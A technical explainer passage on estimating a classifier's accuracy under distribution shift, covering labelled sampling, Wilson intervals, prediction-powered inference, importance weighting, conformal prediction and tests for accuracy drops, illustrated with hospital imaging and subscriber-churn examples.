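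An estimate from 100 random labels can be about as accurate as one from the best label-free methods. Its average error is 3.2 points when the model's accuracy is 80%, and 4.0 points in the worst case, when accuracy is 50%. On skin images from other institutions, the full version of MOVAL had an average error of 3.9 points. ATC's error was only 0.8 points on natural variants of ImageNet, which would take about 1,600 labels to match at 80% accuracy. But ATC was also off by more than 40 points on the office objects. Its users cannot tell from unlabelled images whether the error will be small or large, whereas the likely error of a random sample can be calculated from the accuracy p and the number of labels n.

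The formula becomes unreliable with few labels. If the classifier is right on all 20 images in a sample, the interval is 100% ± 0, which is absurd. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 examples, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval (1927), which stays between 0 and 100%. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%, and for 80 out of 100 it is 71% to 87%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one also did best on simulated right-or-wrong data, under a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value.

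Related images provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a sample of 400 images consists of four from each of 100 patients, and the classifier is always right on all four or wrong on all four. The sample provides only as much information as 100 independent images, so the interval is ±8 points instead of ±4. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for such clusters also gave unreliable intervals in small samples.

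Rare classes also need more labels. If 5% of images show tumours, a sample of 400 contains about 20 such images. If the classifier finds the tumour in 16 of 20, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%.

### Choosing which images to label

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. The hospital divides its images into groups, for example by confidence, and labels a random sample from each. Suppose the classifier is 98% accurate on the more confident half of the images and 62% accurate on the rest. Labelling 200 images from each half gives an interval of ±3.5 points for overall accuracy, compared with ±3.9 for 400 images drawn at random from the whole collection.

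In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024), evaluating one image classifier with stratified sampling took about a tenth as many labels on CIFAR-10 and a fifth as many on photographs of cars, but saved none on frames from a simulated environment. The savings depended on how well the predictions used to form the groups matched the classifier's actual errors.

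A riskier version, called Neyman allocation, takes more labels from the groups where results should vary most. In the example, it would take about 90 labels from the confident half and 310 from the other, which narrows the interval to ±3.1 points. But this relies on confidence predicting accuracy. If a shift has cut accuracy in the confident half to 60%, the same allocation gives ±5.7 points, which is wider than the ±4.8 from simple random sampling. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) called confidence-based stratified sampling fragile because confidence is least trustworthy when the classifier does badly in use. A poor allocation widens the interval, but the estimate is still right on average provided that each group is weighted by its size.

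### Combining labels with confidence

Confidence can also improve the accuracy estimate after the hospital has labelled a sample. Suppose the classifier's average confidence is 82% on all the target images. On a random sample of 200 that the hospital has labelled, average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 69%. The classifier is overconfident by 11 points on the sample, and subtracting this from 82% gives an estimated accuracy of 71% on all the target images.

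The estimate is higher than 69% because the sample happened to contain slightly more low-confidence images than the whole collection. This is an example of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For accuracy, the formula is

estimate = average confidence on unlabelled images + (accuracy − average confidence) on labelled images.

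Fogliato and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. It does the same subtraction as DoC, but it measures overconfidence on the target instead of the source, so it doesn't require overconfidence to be the same on both.

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V(confidence − right) / n + V(confidence) / N),

where V is the variance, "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images. When N is large, the second term is tiny. The interval is then narrower than the one from labels alone if confidence minus correctness varies less than correctness does.

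It matters whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but not how high it is overall, because the formula subtracts any constant excess. Suppose the confidences in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points and there are very many unlabelled images. The labels alone give a margin of ±6.4 points.

| Correlation of confidence with being right | PPI | PPI with the best weight |
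|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±7.0 | ±6.4 |
| 0.2 | ±6.5 | ±6.3 |
| 0.4 | ±5.9 | ±5.9 |
| 0.6 | ±5.2 | ±5.1 |

When confidence is uninformative, plain PPI is worse than ignoring the confidences. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight. In the example, the labelled accuracy is 69% and the adjustment is 2 points, so a weight of 1 gives 71%, 0.5 gives 70% and 0 gives 69%. The best weight is roughly the covariance between confidence and correctness divided by the variance of confidence.

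The covariance has to be estimated from the labelled images, and the estimate is poor when there are few of them. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when this cancels the benefit. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. They give a more complicated formula for right-or-wrong outcomes. They also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate accuracy tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in two and using each half to choose the weight for the other avoids this, but raises the correlation needed.

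The gain also has an upper limit. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that combining right-or-wrong verdicts on a model's answers with a random labelled sample multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. A correlation of 0.4 makes 200 labels worth at most 238, and a tenfold gain would need a correlation of about 0.95. If the verdicts come from a second model that is no more accurate than the first, the factor is at most two. When language models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions in experiments, the gain from right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Checking a classifier against a foundation model of similar accuracy can therefore save at most half the labels.

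PPI still needs a random labelled sample from the target, and the classifier must not have been trained on those labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls breaking the second condition double-dipping, and shows on housing data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. A hospital that fine-tunes its classifier on 200 labelled images needs other labelled images to test it.

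### Reweighting old labels

A hospital that cannot label its own images may be able to reuse the first hospital's labels. Under covariate shift, source results need only count in the proportions found in the target. This is importance weighting:

estimated accuracy = Σ w(x) × right(x) / Σ w(x),

where the sums run over the labelled source images and w(x) is how many times more common the input x is in the target than in the source. Confidence plays no part in the formula.

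In the earlier example, older patients account for half of the source's images and 80% of the target's, so their images get a weight of 1.6 and younger patients' images a weight of 0.4. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 65% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 95% = 71%, which is correct.

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier because it depends heavily on a few images. The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², roughly estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative. The table gives it for 1,000 source labels and the same target.

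| Older patients in source | Weight of each older patient's image | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 735 |
| 20% | 4 | 308 |
| 5% | 16 | 78 |
| 1% | 80 | 16 |
| 0% | undefined | none |

If 5% of the thousand old labelled images come from older patients, labelling a new random sample of 100 target images would be more useful than reweighting the old ones. If none do, reweighting fails completely, because every labelled image comes from a younger patient. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 95% whatever the weights, although the true accuracy is 71%.

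In practice, w(x) is unknown for images, so analysts usually train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into weights. If the new scanner leaves a recognisable mark on every image, this classifier separates the two hospitals perfectly, and no source image appears to resemble the target, even if the mark has no effect on the diagnosis. Weighting on a few variables, such as age, avoids this problem but requires the model to be equally accurate at both hospitals for patients of the same age.

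Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. In the example with the values a and b, weights of 1.6 for class 0 and 0.4 for class 1 give the correct accuracy of 84%. The target's class frequencies are hard to estimate without labels. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed a way to estimate the weights from unlabelled target inputs, including when the outcome is a number instead of a class. Their method requires every outcome in the target to also occur in the source.

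### When people and data pipelines both change

Importance weighting assumes that a change in the recorded inputs reflects a change in the people or things they describe, but a fault in the software that prepares the data can produce the same change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) studies both kinds of change together. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave.

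Suppose recorded listening falls. If subscribers really are listening less, more of them will leave. But if a faulty link between two tables has replaced half the listening records with zeros, they are no more likely to leave than before. Importance weighting would match the users with false zeros to the inactive users in the old data, many of whom left.

The researchers compared importance weighting with optimal transport. Here, optimal transport pairs each new record with an old labelled one and assumes that the outcome stayed the same while the recorded inputs changed. The table gives the error, in points, in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

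| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Faulty link between tables | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held and was worse than doing nothing when both changes occurred.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault in the old labelled data. If a link between tables now fails for half of the users, their method deletes the same fields for a random half of the old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then weights the old records to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not touch, and measures the model's performance on them. When fields were missing for the subscriber model, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points under the assumption of no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with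 the combined method. The combined method also had the lowest error in most other tests, but when fields were missing from loan data, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1.

The researchers inserted the faults themselves, and in the main tests the method received full information about them. When they combined four faults and hid some from the method, errors grew as they hid more. The method also cannot reproduce a population change that does not appear in the unaffected features. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

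### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes rather than a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but does not guarantee the model's accuracy.

The common version starts with labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on, say 99 of them. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, and the 90th smallest score is the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. An image with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 5% gets one class, and an image with 50%, 35% and 15% gets two.

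If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. This holds for any classifier, even one whose confidence is not calibrated, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

The guarantee applies to coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true class, averaged over all images. Coverage might be 97% for younger patients and 83% for older ones, which averages 90% if the groups are equal in size. If older patients make up 80% of a second hospital's images, coverage there falls to 0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 83% = 85.8%. A new scanner could lower it further by reducing the probability the model gives to the true class within each group.

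Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted the method to that kind of shift by weighting each score by importance before finding the threshold. The new image also gets a weight, and its unknown score is treated as infinitely large. If the new image has more than 10% of the total weight, the threshold for 90% coverage is infinite and the set contains every class. With 99 source images, of which five are from older patients, a new older patient's image would have about 14% of the weight. The set would then contain every class, which is the right response to so little relevant evidence. The guarantee requires the true weights, so estimating them brings back the problems of importance weighting.

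Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, made no assumption about the shift but required the true label after each prediction. Their method adjusts the permitted miss rate α_t as it goes:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size and miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the true class and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.45 points, which enlarges later sets, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. The two balance when one set in ten misses. Over 10,000 predictions with these settings, the miss rate must end up within about 1.8 points of 10%, whatever the data do. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the method can miss often just after a sudden shift and make up for it later with very large sets.

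Neither repair estimates accuracy. A classifier that is right 40% of the time can have 90% coverage if its prediction sets are large enough, because a set containing every class always includes the correct one. Valid coverage also only loosely limits the error rate among cases that look certain. If 60% of the sets contain a single class and 10% of all sets miss the correct class, the error rate among the single-class sets could be anything from 0 to 17%.

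### Testing for a harmful drop

Sometimes a hospital only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than it can tolerate, which is simple to test with labelled images. Suppose the classifier was 90% accurate at the first hospital and the second accepts a drop of up to five percentage points. If the classifier is right on 180 of 200 images chosen at random from the second hospital, the one-sided 95% Wilson lower limit on its accuracy there is 86%, so the hospital can rule out a larger drop with 95% confidence.

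Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, try to answer the same question without target labels. They use labelled source data to train a small model that takes twelve signals, including the top probability, its lead over the second and the size of the logits, and estimates the chance that each answer is right. They average these chances over source test data and over the user's data, then compare the two averages with a non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, and the filter outputs "suitable" only if the data give strong evidence against this. Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive", which can mean the classifier is worse or there are too few data.

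The test can limit wrong "suitable" verdicts to 5%, but only if the estimated chances are right on average on both datasets, or if the user knows how far off they are. Suppose the margin is three points and the estimates are right on the source but four points too high on the target. The estimated accuracy would then have to be at least one point higher on the target than on the source to justify a "suitable" verdict, but a user without labels would not know that the target estimates are too high.

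On satellite images, accuracy dropped by more than three points in about 8,400 runs, and the filter never returned "suitable" in any of them. This is weaker evidence than 8,400 independent runs would be, because the full set of nearly 29,000 runs combined only 46 user datasets and three trained models with different splits of the source data. Satellite images are also a favourable case, since DoC and ATC had estimated accuracy on them with errors of only 3 to 6 points. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and exclude label shift. They suggest occasionally labelling a small target sample to measure the error in the estimates. Using that measurement to correct the estimates amounts to prediction-powered inference, with the same sampling error.

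Another kind of test, by Ginsberg and colleagues (2023), uses critics like those of Rosenfeld and Garg. It trains an ensemble of critics to fit the true labels of the source data while disagreeing with the classifier on target inputs. According to Marchant and colleagues, it gives disagreement a very small weight, about one divided by the number of source examples, so that fitting the source labels comes first. Unusually frequent disagreement is a reason to collect labels, but it does not measure the loss of accuracy.

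Repeated testing needs a correction, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent. The size of a detected shift is also a poor guide to the harm it does. In the subscriber example, Leest and colleagues found a week in which a link to user profiles failed for many users and a payment code changed. Repairing the link would barely have helped, while the changed payment code mattered much more.

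### Late and selective labels

In many applications, labels arrive on their own but late. A bank may learn of fraud only when a customer disputes a charge, and of a loan default only months after lending. For the subscriber model, labels took 37 days. If accuracy were falling by one point a week, accuracy measured on the latest labels would be about five points higher than current accuracy.

The labels that arrive first can also be unrepresentative. Leest and colleagues used a dataset of loans that had already ended, in repayment or default. It included recently issued loans only if they had ended early, so they excluded the most recently issued loans. A bank that tested its model on every loan with a known outcome would have the same problem.

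A more serious problem occurs when the model's answers determine which cases get a true label. Suppose a model classifies 100 of 1,000 images as "tumour" and is right on 88 of them. It classifies the other 900 as "normal" and is right on 837. If the hospital biopsies only the patients classified as "tumour", it will learn that 88% of those answers are right, but not that the model missed 63 tumours and detected only 58% of the total.

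When the chance of having a label depends on the unknown outcome itself, neither PPI nor more labels collected the same way would correct the bias. In tests on housing data, Song and colleagues found that every method was biased in this case, including using the labels alone.

The hospital can solve the problem by also checking a random sample of the "normal" images. Suppose it checks 90 of the 900 and finds 84 correct and six missed tumours. Each checked image represents ten, so the estimate is 60 missed tumours and an overall accuracy of (88 + 840)/1,000 = 92.8%, close to the true 92.5%. The weights are exact because the hospital chose the sampling rate. The estimate is still very uncertain, since the Wilson interval for six out of 90 corresponds to a range of 28 to 124 missed tumours.
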